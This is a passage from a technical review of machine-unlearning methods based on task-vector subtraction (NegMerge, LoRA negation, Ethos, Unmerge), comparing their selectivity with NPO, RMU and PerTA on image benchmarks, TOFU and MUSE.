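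### What sign agreement achieved

For the eight standard image tasks, Kim and colleagues trained 30 copies that differed in the random distortions applied to the training images. The table shows the average target accuracy (%) after subtraction. On each model, the three methods differed by less than 0.6 points in ImageNet accuracy.

| Vector subtracted | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
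| Best single copy | 23.6 | 20.6 | 19.2 |
| Plain average of all copies | 22.5 | 21.5 | 18.1 |
| NegMerge | 20.8 | 19.2 | 17.3 |

NegMerge's gains over the best single copy are consistent but small, between 1.4 and 2.9 points. On ViT-L/14, more than half of the gain comes from averaging alone. Two tasks on that model, satellite images from RESISC45 and scenes from SUN397, improved by about 8 points each, while the other tasks got worse on average. On EuroSAT, the best single copy produced more forgetting than NegMerge.

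A separate test supports the idea that the agreeing entries contain more of the target. Kim and colleagues subtracted either the agreeing entries or only the conflicting ones from ViT-B/32, with ImageNet accuracy at about 60 percent in both cases. Accuracy on Cars fell from about 60 percent to 27.4 percent with the agreeing entries and to 40.2 percent with the conflicting ones. The conflicting entries are therefore less effective for the edit, but they aren't noise, since subtracting them also removed a good deal of the skill.

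This test can't fully separate the effect of agreement in sign from the effect of size. An entry that is large compared with its variation between copies will rarely change sign, so a filter for agreement also tends to keep large entries. Kim and colleagues compared NegMerge with other merging methods, some of which use size, but those methods kept about half of the entries. A fairer control would keep the same small share of entries as NegMerge, chosen by size alone or at random.

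The reduction in side effects was clearest when the vectors were added rather than subtracted. The best single vector for Cars raised ViT-B/32's accuracy on Cars to 86.6 percent but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 66.7 to 52.7. The NegMerge vector reached 87.1 percent on Cars and left ImageNet at 61.7. A plain average reached 87.2 but left ImageNet at 55.3, so averaging doesn't account for most of the benefit. The advantage is smaller after subtraction, partly because the engineer has already tuned $\lambda$ to protect ImageNet.

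Results on ordinary image classifiers depended heavily on the request. For forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the average gap from a retrained model was 1.62 points with the best single vector and 1.07 with NegMerge. On Tiny ImageNet, the gap fell only from 17.54 to 17.46, and the edited model classified about 76 percent of the retained training images correctly, compared with almost 100 percent for the retrained model. Randomly chosen images have little in common that distinguishes them from the rest, so the fine-tuned copies share few weight changes specific to those images. Tang and colleagues treat random subsets as the extreme case of a request their own method cannot separate.

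### What NegMerge costs

The merging itself is fast. Combining 30 copies of ViT-B/32 took 37 seconds, compared with 12 for a plain average. Kim and colleagues then tune $\lambda$ for one vector instead of 30. They also update the record of agreeing signs as each copy finishes, so they don't need to store all the copies.

Training still takes most of the compute. Kim and colleagues say that NegMerge requires no extra training, but that is true only if the engineer would have trained all the copies anyway. Someone content with one reasonable fine-tuning run would have to do 10 to 30 times as much training. Ten copies may be enough, since accuracy on Cars was 26.6 percent with 10 copies and 27.4 percent with 30, while accuracy on SUN397 was 48.7 percent with 10 and 47.2 percent with 30. With five copies, accuracy on Cars was still 30.5 percent.

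### Stable changes can still be shared changes

Sign agreement tests whether a change is repeatable, not whether it is specific to the target. In the two-weight example, every copy trained on the forget input increases the first weight, so the signs always agree, NegMerge keeps the entry, and the retain output falls exactly as it does under plain negation. On TOFU, every copy would presumably learn the format of the answers along with the facts about the forgotten authors, so the filter would not remove the format from the vector.

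NegMerge should therefore work best when much of the damage comes from chance effects of training, and worst when it comes from knowledge that the forget and retain sets share. PerTA directly targets damage from shared knowledge, but it needs retained examples. With those examples, an engineer could use both filters, first deleting entries that vary between copies and then weighting the rest by their gradients.

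Kim and colleagues tested only image models. They expect the method to carry over to language models because both often use transformers, but a shared architecture doesn't show that facts produce stable and separable weight changes. They acknowledge that the method lacks theoretical justification. In their appendix, they argue that a sparser vector keeps the edited model closer to the original, in a region where loss is low. But depending on $\lambda$, a sparse edit can move the weights as far as a dense one, and an edit that stays close enough to be safe may leave the target knowledge intact.

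PerTA and NegMerge both alter a vector after training, when its entries have already adjusted to one another, so deleting some entries can spoil the effect of the rest. Wuerkaixi and colleagues instead apply a trainable mask to the gradients while the copy learns the forget set. The mask concentrates the learning in a limited set of weights, which can adapt to the restriction before the subtraction.

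## Subtracting only a low-rank part or a subspace

A filter that works entry by entry can't separate two skills that use the same weights, even though the skills may use those weights in different combinations. Suppose fine-tuning raises two weights by 0.01 each. The output then rises by 0.02 for an input of (1, 1) but stays the same for (1, −1), because the two changes cancel. Subtracting the whole task vector therefore affects only the first input. If a filter removed one of the two entries, subtracting the other would affect both inputs.

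The change in this example acts along one direction, (1, 1), and has no effect on inputs at right angles to it. Several methods therefore choose directions instead of individual weights. Some limit the fine-tuning to a few directions, and others pick directions from an existing weight change.

### Negating a low-rank adapter

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) restricts how training can change each weight matrix. The original matrix $W$ stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is the change, $\Delta W = BA$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The change affects an input only through the input's dot products with the 16 rows of $A$.

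Flipping the sign of every number in the adapter leaves the model unchanged, because $(-B)(-A) = BA$. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore negate only $B$ in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*. Similarly, multiplying one matrix by the scaling coefficient $\lambda$ scales the edit by $\lambda$, but multiplying both scales it by $\lambda^2$.

Combining two adapters has a similar trap. If an engineer adds their matrices separately, the product contains two unwanted terms:

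$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1.$$

If both adapters have the same $A$, the extra terms only double the result. Otherwise, it is safer to multiply each adapter's matrices first and then add or subtract the products.

Zhang and colleagues also negated (IA)³, a smaller kind of adapter that multiplies some of the network's activations by trained factors. These factors start at 1, so negating the change from training turns a factor $l$ into $2-l$. For example, 1.1 becomes 0.9.

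They repeated Ilharco and colleagues' toxic-text experiment on GPT-2 Large with each of the two adapters and with full fine-tuning, and tuned $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each method. The original model's perplexity was 16.44, and 5.8 percent of the texts it generated were toxic.

| Fine-tuning method | Toxic texts after fine-tuning (%) | Toxic texts after negation (%) | Perplexity after negation |
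|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 50.2 | 2.0 | 16.94 |
| LoRA, $\lambda = 1$ | 34.3 | 0.1 | 16.67 |
| (IA)³, $\lambda = 0.6$ | 20.5 | 0.9 | 16.92 |

Negating the LoRA adapter left one toxic text in 1,000, compared with 20 for negating the full vector, and raised perplexity by less than half as much. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because Ilharco and colleagues got only 8 toxic texts in 1,000 with full fine-tuning. LoRA still did better than both full fine-tuning runs on toxicity and perplexity.

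Parameter count can't fully explain why adapters do less damage, although Zhang and colleagues suggest the reason is that adapters modify far fewer parameters. Once merged into the model, $BA$ can change every entry of the matrices it applies to. (IA)³ usually trains fewer parameters than LoRA, yet it removed less toxicity and raised perplexity more. Low rank doesn't guarantee selectivity either, since the edits that lowered Park and Cho's CIFAR-100 score by 13 points were also low-rank.

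A second experiment used Alpaca-LoRA, a version of Meta's LLaMA model fine-tuned with an adapter to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained that adapter further on 26,792 toxic examples and subtracted the resulting change with $\lambda = 0.4$. On 100 instructions designed to draw toxic replies, the share of toxic replies fell from 20 to 6 percent. On 100 ordinary instructions, GPT-4's average helpfulness rating fell slightly, from 7.87 to 7.63. Human judges preferred the edited model's reply on 27 of the ordinary instructions and the original model's on 31, and rated the rest as ties.

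Keeping an adapter as a separate file and applying it when the model runs is convenient, but it leaves the original weights recoverable, as in a linearised model. For unlearning, an engineer therefore has to merge the change into the weights and distribute only the result.

### Extraction before subtraction

A low-rank task vector can still contain useful skills. An adapter trained to give false answers must also learn to write fluent, relevant answers, and plain subtraction removes that skill too. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023), Hu, Li and colleagues use a second adapter to identify the useful part. They train an "expert" on ordinary instructions and answers, and an "anti-expert" on false or toxic answers. They then work on the full product $BA$ of each adapter, one row at a time.

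1. Take the matching rows $v^+$ from the expert and $v^-$ from the anti-expert, and scale each to length 1.
2. Add the two scaled rows. The sum, $v^\circ$, points halfway between them and stands for what they share.
3. Split $v^-$ into a part along $v^\circ$ and a remainder at right angles to it. The remainder is the deficiency:
$$\text{Ext}(v^-) = v^- - \frac{v^-\cdot v^\circ}{\lVert v^\circ\rVert^2}\,v^\circ.$$
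4. Subtract only the remainder from the expert's row, $v' = v^+ - \lambda\,\text{Ext}(v^-)$.

For example, let the expert's row be (4, 3) and the anti-expert's (4, −3). The halfway direction is (1, 0), so the shared part is (4, 0) and the deficiency is (0, −3). With $\lambda = 1$, plain subtraction gives (0, 6) and loses the shared part completely, while extraction gives (4, 6).

The split produces a shared part even when the two rows are at right angles and share nothing. If the expert's row is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1), the method treats (0.5, 0.5) as shared and (−0.5, 0.5) as the deficiency. Subtracting the deficiency from the expert's row gives (1.5, −0.5), which increases the expert's original entry by half. So some of the benefit may come from strengthening the expert, and scaling up the expert alone would be a useful control.

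Hu and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B with rank-16 adapters. They trained the false anti-expert on untruthful answers that ChatGPT wrote to the instructions in the expert's training set. The table shows results for experts trained on two instruction sets and tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. ChatGPT judged whether the free-form answers were true.

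| Adapter | Alpaca-GPT4, multiple choice (%) | Alpaca-GPT4, true free answers (%) | WizardLM, multiple choice (%) | WizardLM, true free answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 33.3 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 25.0 |
| Anti-expert | 25.8 | 8.1 | 25.9 | 8.0 |
| Plain subtraction, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 33.5 | 32.3 | 32.4 | 24.8 |
| Extraction, $\lambda = 1$ | 35.0 | 33.7 | 32.7 | 24.7 |
| Extraction, best $\lambda$ | 36.0 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 25.5 |

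The gains were small, at most about 3 points over the expert, and the WizardLM model's free-form answers hardly improved. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model prefers correct answers and summaries to invented ones, extraction did better than plain subtraction on questions but slightly worse on summaries.

The method's clearer advantage is that it works at larger values of $\lambda$. Plain subtraction worked best at $\lambda = 0.2$, and larger values made the model repeat itself and answer less accurately. With extraction, the best value for Alpaca-GPT4 was 2, and the text did not degenerate. This supports the idea that plain subtraction removed something the model needed to write properly. But truthfulness is a general tendency, so the experiment gives no evidence about removing a particular fact.

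### Ethos: filtering in the model's own directions

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*, look for the useful part of a task vector in the structure of the model's weights. Their method uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each linking one input direction $v_k$ to one output direction $u_k$ with a strength $s_k$:

$$W = \sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^\top.$$

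The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmless auxiliary data with the same format as the unwanted data, such as non-toxic comments. Call the change $\tau_{\text{aux}}$.
2. Decompose each weight matrix of that copy to get the directions $U$ and $V$.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the original on the unwanted data, and express its weight change $\Delta W$ in those directions: $S = U^\top \Delta W\, V$.
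4. Set every entry of $S$ to zero unless its size is at least 3 percent of the largest entry's.
5. Convert the filtered matrix $\tilde S$ back to ordinary weights, $\tilde\tau = U\tilde S V^\top$, and compute $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \tau_{\text{aux}} - \lambda\tilde\tau$.

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $S$ measures how much fine-tuning changed the link from input direction $j$ to output direction $i$. The filter deletes entries smaller than 3 percent of the largest one, so if the largest is 0.5, it deletes everything smaller than 0.015. Gao and colleagues chose 3 percent after trying five values from 1 to 9 percent.

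They argue that general knowledge produces small entries because the model already has it, while unwanted knowledge is new and produces large ones. But an entry's size measures how unfamiliar the training data was, not how harmful it was. Toxic comments, for example, may also teach the model an unfamiliar informal style. And if the model has already memorised the text it should forget, further training on it may produce only small changes, which the filter would delete.

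Toxicity results for Meta's OPT-1.3B show the filter's effect separately from that of the auxiliary data. All the edits use $\lambda = 0.6$.

| Auxiliary change added | Filter | Toxic texts (%) | Mean toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 15.5 | 0.222 | 12.52 |
| No | No (plain negation) | 1.0 | 0.037 | 16.65 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 | 0.045 | 16.60 |
| Yes | No | 1.0 | 0.020 | 12.68 |
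| Yes | Yes (Ethos) | 0.0 | 0.014 | 12.59 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the auxiliary change, which lowers perplexity by about 4 points, while the filter lowers it by less than 0.1. Gao and colleagues say the auxiliary data matters because it aligns the directions, which lets the filter work. There may be a simpler explanation. The unfiltered version adds the weight change from training on non-toxic comments and subtracts the change from training on toxic ones. This is close to subtracting the difference between two copies, which cancels much of what they share without a filter.

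The filter also made little difference on Alpaca-7B, a model tuned to follow instructions. With 200 prompts and $\lambda = 0.5$, 6 percent of replies were toxic without the filter and 5 percent with it, a difference of two replies.

To test bias removal, Gao and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, one more stereotyped than the other. The stereotyped sentences served as the unwanted data and the others as the auxiliary data. They scored the edited GPT-2 models on a separate test that combines fairness with language ability, where 100 is ideal. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, Ethos scored 67.9 for gender and 73.3 for religion, compared with 66.5 and 71.1 for plain negation. Plain negation did better for race, with 73.4 to Ethos's 71.6.

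The memorisation test is the most relevant to unlearning. GPT-Neo 1.3B was given the first 50 tokens of passages from its pre-training data and reproduced the next 50 exactly for 44.7 percent of them. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it further on these passages and subtracted the change in weights with $\lambda = 1$. Plain negation cut exact recitation to 3.8 percent and raised perplexity from 11.29 to 11.80. Ethos cut recitation to 4.4 percent and raised perplexity to 11.77. This test used no auxiliary data, and Ethos's filter brought no clear advantage.

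Plain negation did well in this test, although continued fine-tuning had almost no effect on MUSE. The edit came fairly close to the level of GPT-2 1.5B, which never trained on this dataset and reproduced 1.9 percent of the passages. The original model recited fewer than half the passages exactly, so its copy could still be fine-tuned to recite more of them. Exact recitation is a lenient measure of forgetting, because one wrong token in 50 is enough for a passage to count as forgotten.

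### Unmerge: finding the forget part of an existing change

The methods above all train a copy on the unwanted data. Tang and colleagues' method, Unmerge, instead starts from the change that fine-tuning has already made, $\tau_m = \theta - \theta_0$, and calculates which part to subtract. It relies on the fact that each gradient step changes a linear layer's weights only along the inputs that the layer received, as in the two-weight example. If inputs from the forget set occupy a few directions, most of what the layer learned from them should lie along those directions.

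1. Run the forget and retain sets through the original model and record the inputs to each layer.
2. For each layer, find a small set of directions for the forget inputs and another for the retain inputs. These form the columns of $Q_F$ and $Q_R$.
3. Write the part to subtract as $\tau_F = BQ_F^\top$ and solve for $B$.
4. Subtract $\lambda\tau_F$ from the layer's weights.

The form of $\tau_F$ already provides some protection. An input at right angles to every forget direction has $Q_F^\top x = 0$, so the edit can't change the layer's response to it. The remaining difficulty is with directions that both sets use, which the objective handles:

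$$\min_{\tau_F}\ \lVert(\tau_m-\tau_F)P_F\rVert_F^2 + \rho\,\lVert\tau_F P_R\rVert_F^2 + \gamma\,\lVert\tau_F\rVert_F^2.$$

$P_F = Q_FQ_F^\top$ keeps only the part of an input that lies in the forget directions, and $P_R$ does the same for the retain directions. The first term makes $\tau_F$ match the existing change on forget directions, the second discourages effects on retain directions, and the third keeps the edit small. (The paper writes $\alpha$ for the scaling coefficient $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ for the retain penalty $\rho$.)

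Because the columns of $Q_F$ have length 1 and are at right angles, the problem reduces to one in $B$ alone. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$B^\star = \tau_m Q_F\big((1+\gamma)I + \rho\,CC^\top\big)^{-1},\qquad C = Q_F^\top Q_R.$$

The matrix $C$ holds the overlaps between the forget and retain directions. After a suitable rotation, each forget direction has a single overlap $\sigma$ with the retain directions, from 0 for a private direction to 1 for a fully shared one. The solution subtracts a fraction $1/(1+\gamma+\rho\sigma^2)$ of the existing change along each forget direction. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 5$, this fraction is 67 percent for a private direction and 15 percent for a fully shared one. Raising $\rho$ to 50 lowers the fraction for a fully shared direction to 2 percent without affecting private directions.

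If there is only one forget direction, the objective only determines how far to move along it. In the two-weight example, Unmerge would therefore be equivalent to using a smaller coefficient, as in PerTA. Unmerge can be more selective when the forget inputs have several directions and the retain inputs share only some of them.

### What the three terms control

Tang and colleagues prove two bounds for each layer. Let $\nu_1 \ge \nu_2 \ge \dots$ be the average squared sizes of the forget inputs along their principal directions, and $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ the same for the retain inputs. With $k$ directions in each set,

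$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\lVert(\tau_m-\lambda\tau_F)x\rVert^2 \le \nu_1\lVert(\tau_m-\lambda\tau_F)P_F\rVert_F^2+\nu_{k+1}\lVert\tau_m-\lambda\tau_F\rVert_F^2,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\lVert\lambda\tau_F x\rVert^2 \le \lambda^2\big(\mu_1\lVert\tau_F P_R\rVert_F^2+\mu_{k+1}\lVert\tau_F\rVert_F^2\big).$$

The first bound limits how strongly the remaining fine-tuning change responds to forget inputs, and the objective's first term controls its main part. The second bound limits how much the edit disturbs retain inputs. The objective's second term controls this disturbance along the main retain directions, and its third term controls the rest.

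These bounds don't show how close the edited model comes to a retrained one. A retrained model still responds to forget inputs through features they share with retained data, so pushing the response towards zero can make it weaker than the retrained model's. The bounds also apply to each layer separately, although editing one layer changes the inputs to the next.

For their image experiments, Tang and colleagues scored each edit by comparing the edited model's accuracy with the retrained model's on the forget, retain and test sets. They multiplied the three degrees of agreement, so a score of 1 means all three match. The table shows the results of dropping terms when editing a pre-trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, to forget five classes of trees from CIFAR-100. They retuned $\lambda$ for each version. The rows are three ways of choosing forget directions. The first takes the directions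 in which forget inputs vary most, and the other two use simple classifiers that separate groups of forget inputs from retain inputs.

| Forget directions | First term only | First and third | First and second | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variation | 0.480 | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Classifiers, automatic groups | 0.616 | 0.690 | 0.978 | 0.970 |
| Classifiers, one per class | 0.809 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 0.946 |

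The retain penalty accounts for most of the gain. Without it, the edit removes everything the layer computes along the forget directions, including what the model uses to classify other classes.

Tang and colleagues produced the image results by starting from $B = \tau_mQ_F$ and taking 100 optimisation steps, not by using the closed-form solution. Those steps can move each entry by only about 0.1, so the largest entries stop short of the solution. This matters little for the classifier-based directions. But for the largest-variation directions in a network trained from scratch, the exact solution at the chosen penalty removed almost nothing, and the forgetting came from 0.36 percent of the entries. When the researchers tuned the exact solution separately, it matched the short run to within 0.01 or beat it in five of six settings.

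Unmerge doesn't strictly need the earlier checkpoint. When Tang and colleagues set $\theta_0$ to zero, so that $\tau_m$ became the entire weight matrix, and retuned $\lambda$, the classifier-based versions scored about as well as before or better. The largest-variation version fell from 0.987 to 0.942. All three versions failed with a different pre-trained checkpoint, scoring between 0.06 and 0.47. The success with zero makes the method useful to someone who has no earlier checkpoint, but it also means that the results depend mostly on the choice of directions. With $\theta_0 = 0$, the edit weakens the layer's response to certain inputs, whatever training produced that response.

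### Overlap by depth

The directions also show where in a network forgetting is likely to do the most damage. Tang and colleagues measure how much of each forget direction lies within the space of retain directions, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For the tree classes in ResNet-50, this overlap was 0.8 to 1.0 in the first two of the network's four main blocks and 0.4 to 0.6 in the last. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which trees share with other objects, while late layers respond to parts and whole objects.

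Some of the decline occurs just because the layers get wider. Each set had 16 directions. A random direction would have an overlap of about 0.5 with any 16-dimensional space in a layer with 64 input channels, but only about 0.09 in a layer with 2,048. The measured overlap of 0.4 to 0.6 in the last block is therefore well above chance. In the final layer, which picks the class, the overlap was only 0.08 to 0.20 for the classifier-based directions but stayed near 0.5 for the directions of largest variation.

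When Tang and colleagues left the first 35 or 40 of the 53 convolutional layers unchanged, the network forgot the trees as well as when they edited every layer, and its accuracy on retained and test images was 2 to 5 points higher. They expect forgetting a colour or texture to require editing earlier layers. Editing only late layers leaves any tree-specific features in the early layers intact, so someone could use them again by retraining the late layers.

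### Requests with no subspace of their own

Unmerge removes what the forget examples have in common, so those examples must share something that the retained data lacks. Before editing, Tang and colleagues check this with a separability score, which is the share of the forget inputs' variation that the chosen directions capture, multiplied by one minus their average overlap with the retain directions. For the five tree classes in a network trained from scratch, the directions captured 0.438 of the variation and their average overlap was 0.611, giving a score of 0.17. For 2,500 images drawn at random from all 100 classes, the score was 0.07.

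Unmerge failed, as the low score predicted. A pre-trained network retrained without the random images still classified about 85 percent of them correctly, because it had learned the same classes from other pictures. No setting of Unmerge could match that figure on the forget set without also lowering accuracy on the retain set, which fell by 13 points when the figures matched.

But a good score doesn't guarantee success. In another test, the forget set was a random half of the training images from each tree class, and the other half stayed in the retain set. The score was again 0.17, because trees still differ from other classes. The table shows accuracy in percent for the network trained from scratch, with forget directions chosen by largest variation.

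| Model | Forget half | Retained half | Tree test images | Other test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| Retrained | 70.6 | 99.9 | 66.4 | 76.8 |
| Unmerge | 72.1 | 72.4 | 45.8 | 76.7 |

Unmerge made the model worse at recognising trees in general, so accuracy fell just as far on the half it was meant to keep as on the half it was meant to forget. Measured on the forget half alone, the result looks almost identical to retraining. The same problem may arise when a patient asks a hospital to delete their file, because the features that identify their disease also appear in other patients' files. The score can show that a random set of records has no separate subspace, but it doesn't distinguish a request to delete some records of a concept from a request to delete the whole concept.

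Scores from different datasets aren't comparable either. On Tiny ImageNet, requests to forget groups of animal classes scored only 0.07 to 0.10, about the same as the random CIFAR-100 request, yet Unmerge handled them well. Tang and colleagues suggest dividing the score by the score of a random subset of the same data. But this ratio was about 2.4 for both the trees and the half-classes.

The diagnostics were less reliable on language. Tang and colleagues tried to remove 20 TOFU authors from a three-billion-weight Llama model. With the ordinary largest-variation directions, the forget and retain directions overlapped by 0.87 to 0.91, and the edit lowered the probability of correct answers about both forgotten and retained authors. Yet the ratio to a random subset was 2.8 to 3.4, which would suggest an easy request.

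The edit became selective only after Tang and colleagues removed the 1,024 strongest retain directions from the forget inputs and looked for forget directions in what remained. It then scored about as well as RMU in a preliminary trial. But it needed a $\lambda$ of 64, compared with at most 2.5 for the image models, because fine-tuning had changed the model so little along the remaining directions. They acknowledge that an edit of that size does more than remove what fine-tuning added, because it pushes the model far along directions specific to the forget set.

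## Selectivity compared with optimisation-based methods

Any unlearning method can keep more of a model's knowledge by forgetting less. When Cai and colleagues applied NPO with an added retention term to the MUSE news articles, the model scored 0.525 on questions about the retain set, close to the original's 0.555. But it also scored 0.642 on questions about the articles it was meant to forget, almost the same as the original's 0.644. The retain score alone makes the method look selective, but that score is high only because the model forgot almost no facts.

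### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison therefore matches methods on forgetting before it compares what they retain. The retrained model sets the target for both.

A fair comparison also requires tuning the methods equally. Negation has the scaling coefficient $\lambda$ and the settings of one fine-tuning run to tune. An optimisation-based method has a learning rate, a stopping point and often a weight on the retention term. The stopping point can decide the result. When Zhou and colleagues ran NPO on TOFU's 5 percent forget set, the model lost most of its utility within ten passes of only 6 training steps each.

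A fair comparison also has to match the methods' access to data. Plain negation, gradient ascent and NPO train on the forget set alone, though an engineer may use retained data to choose $\lambda$. Gradient difference and NPO with a retention term use retained examples throughout training. PerTA, which weights each entry of the task vector by its gradients, uses them once to compute its coefficients. Separate fine-tuning also needs an earlier checkpoint, unlike the optimisation-based methods.

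Cai et al. and Tang et al., who ran the comparisons, both proposed improvements on plain negation, so they had more reason to tune their own methods than to tune plain negation or the optimisation-based baselines.

### Fictional authors

The table gives Cai and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2 1B, averaged over the tasks of forgetting 1, 5 and 10 percent of TOFU. Forget quality is on a log scale, where 0 is best.

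| Method | Uses retain set | Forget quality | Extraction, forget set | Extraction, retain set | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | −11.8 | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.599 |
| Retrained model | – | 0.0 | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | No | −81.1 | 0.086 | 0.244 | 0.199 |
| NPO | No | −4.8 | 0.086 | 0.246 | 0.198 |
| Plain negation, $\lambda = 1$ | No | −6.2 | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.495 |
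| Gradient difference | Yes | −8.7 | 0.112 | 0.295 | 0.491 |
| NPO with retention term | Yes | −3.5 | 0.122 | 0.316 | 0.493 |
| PerTA | Yes | −0.7 | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.556 |
| PerTA, squared gradients | Yes | −0.9 | 0.080 | 0.414 | 0.562 |

Plain negation has by far the highest utility among the methods that don't use retained data. Gradient ascent and NPO reduce utility to zero on both larger tasks. Compared with NPO with a retention term, plain negation has the same utility and makes the model forget more, but it preserves less knowledge about the retained authors.

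The averages combine two quite different results, which makes them look like an ordinary trade-off. The next table gives extraction strength for each task and includes negation with half the coefficient, which Cai and colleagues ran as a check on PerTA.

| Method | 1%, forget | 1%, retain | 5%, forget | 5%, retain | 10%, forget | 10%, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.069 | 0.751 | 0.063 | 0.746 | 0.059 | 0.746 |
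| Gradient difference | 0.169 | 0.562 | 0.090 | 0.171 | 0.076 | 0.151 |
| NPO with retention term | 0.174 | 0.656 | 0.098 | 0.139 | 0.093 | 0.151 |
| Plain negation, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.081 | 0.358 | 0.049 | 0.148 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Plain negation, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.116 | 0.611 | 0.090 | 0.396 | 0.082 | 0.309 |

NPO's higher average retention comes almost entirely from the 1 percent task, where it left more than twice as much of the target as retraining did. On the 5 percent task, full-strength negation left half as much of the target as NPO did and had slightly higher retention.

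The training schedule probably explains much of this. Cai and colleagues ran every optimisation-based method for ten epochs with 32 examples per step. If an epoch is one pass over the forget set, as it was for Zhou and colleagues, ten epochs is only 10 to 20 steps on the 1 percent task and about 125 on the 10 percent task. Ten epochs would then be too few for the small task and too many for the large one. For the task vector, Cai and colleagues trained the copy for 20 epochs so that it would converge on the forget set. A separate stopping point for each task might have improved the optimisation-based results considerably.

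Plain negation was not well tuned either. With its coefficient halved, it had two to three times the retention of NPO with a retention term on the two larger tasks, and it left slightly less of the target. Averaged over all three tasks, the halved vector has a forget quality of −1.8 and a utility of 0.565, so it beats both gradient difference and NPO with a retention term on every measure in the first table. The subtraction uses no retained data, but an engineer would normally need some to know that 0.5 is a good coefficient.

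### Larger language models

On the three-billion-weight version of the model, average utility was 0.612 for plain negation and 0.587 for NPO with a retention term. Extraction strength was 0.058 on the forget set and 0.304 on the retain set for plain negation, and 0.147 and 0.415 for NPO. PerTA scored 0.082 and 0.563, with a utility of 0.664. NPO's advantage over plain negation on the retain set again depends on the smallest task. On the 5 percent task, plain negation did better than NPO on forget quality, utility and both extraction scores.

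On the 5 percent task with the eight-billion-weight Llama model, gradient difference, NPO with a retention term and PerTA happened to leave almost the same extraction strength on the forget set, between 0.158 and 0.164. In this nearly matched comparison, they left 0.397, 0.521 and 0.882 respectively on the retain set. This is strong evidence that PerTA is more selective than the two baselines at these settings, though all three methods left about twice as much of the target as retraining did. Cai and colleagues give no result for plain negation on this model, so PerTA's advantage could come from its filter or from using a weaker task vector.

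The methods forgot very different amounts on Microsoft's Phi-3.5. NPO with a retention term had an extraction strength of 0.761 on the retain set and 0.591 on the forget set. PerTA scored 0.412 and 0.107. Gradient difference fell in between, at 0.574 and 0.344, with nearly the same utility as PerTA. Cai and colleagues rank the methods by subtracting the forget score from the retain score, which puts PerTA first with 0.305. This ranking weights retention and forgetting equally, but someone removing private addresses would reject NPO's result however much it retained.

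### RMU and a second set of TOFU results

Other optimisation-based methods may be stronger than NPO with a retention term. In a preliminary trial, Tang and colleagues compared three optimisation-based methods with Unmerge, which subtracts the part of an existing weight change that lies along forget-set directions. The trial used the same three-billion-weight Llama model and 10 percent task as Cai and colleagues. The two groups' scores for the original and retrained models agree, so their results can go in one table.

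| Method | Run by | Forget quality (log) | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | both | −26.4 | 0.666 |
| Retrained model | both | 0.0 | 0.650 |
| Gradient difference | Cai and colleagues | −26.8 | 0.553 |
| Gradient difference | Tang and colleagues | −26.8 | 0.618 |
| NPO with retention term | Cai and colleagues | −7.0 | 0.546 |
| NPO, default settings | Tang and colleagues | −13.7 | 0.601 |
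| Plain negation, $\lambda = 1$ | Cai and colleagues | −10.2 | 0.551 |
| PerTA | Cai and colleagues | −1.7 | 0.649 |
| RMU | Tang and colleagues | −1.0 | 0.633 |
| Unmerge | Tang and colleagues | −0.9 | 0.630 |

RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activations on forget-set text, did far better than full-strength negation with no tuning. PerTA had slightly higher utility than RMU but slightly worse forget quality. Cai and colleagues' main comparisons don't include RMU, so PerTA's lead over NPO doesn't establish that it beats optimisation-based methods in general.

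Unmerge and RMU are practically tied. Before taking logs, their forget qualities are p-values of 0.131 and 0.094, respectively. By the standard approximation for this test, the largest gap between the distributions of the edited and retrained models' truth ratios is about 33 questions out of 400 for Unmerge and 35 for RMU. Tang and colleagues tuned Unmerge lightly, using the retrained model as a guide, and ran the other methods at default settings with one random seed, which alone could explain the two-question difference.

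The retrained model, which is the target, gave the correct answers about the forgotten authors an average probability of 0.12. The average was too low after RMU, at 0.04, and too high after Unmerge, at 0.20.

The gradient-difference rows also suggest how much the settings matter. The two groups got nearly identical forget quality from the method, but their utility scores differ by 0.065, which is more than the gap between several of the methods in the table.

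### News articles

The MUSE news articles gave Cai and colleagues much less clear results.

| Method | Forget-set questions | Recitation | Retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.644 | 0.579 | 0.555 |
| Retrained model | 0.328 | 0.202 | 0.560 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.008 |
| Gradient difference | 0.332 | 0.005 | 0.254 |
| NPO | 0.622 | 0.374 | 0.521 |
| NPO with retention term | 0.642 | 0.494 | 0.525 |
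| Plain negation, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.011 | 0.109 | 0.023 |
| PerTA, squared gradients | 0.385 | 0.191 | 0.464 |

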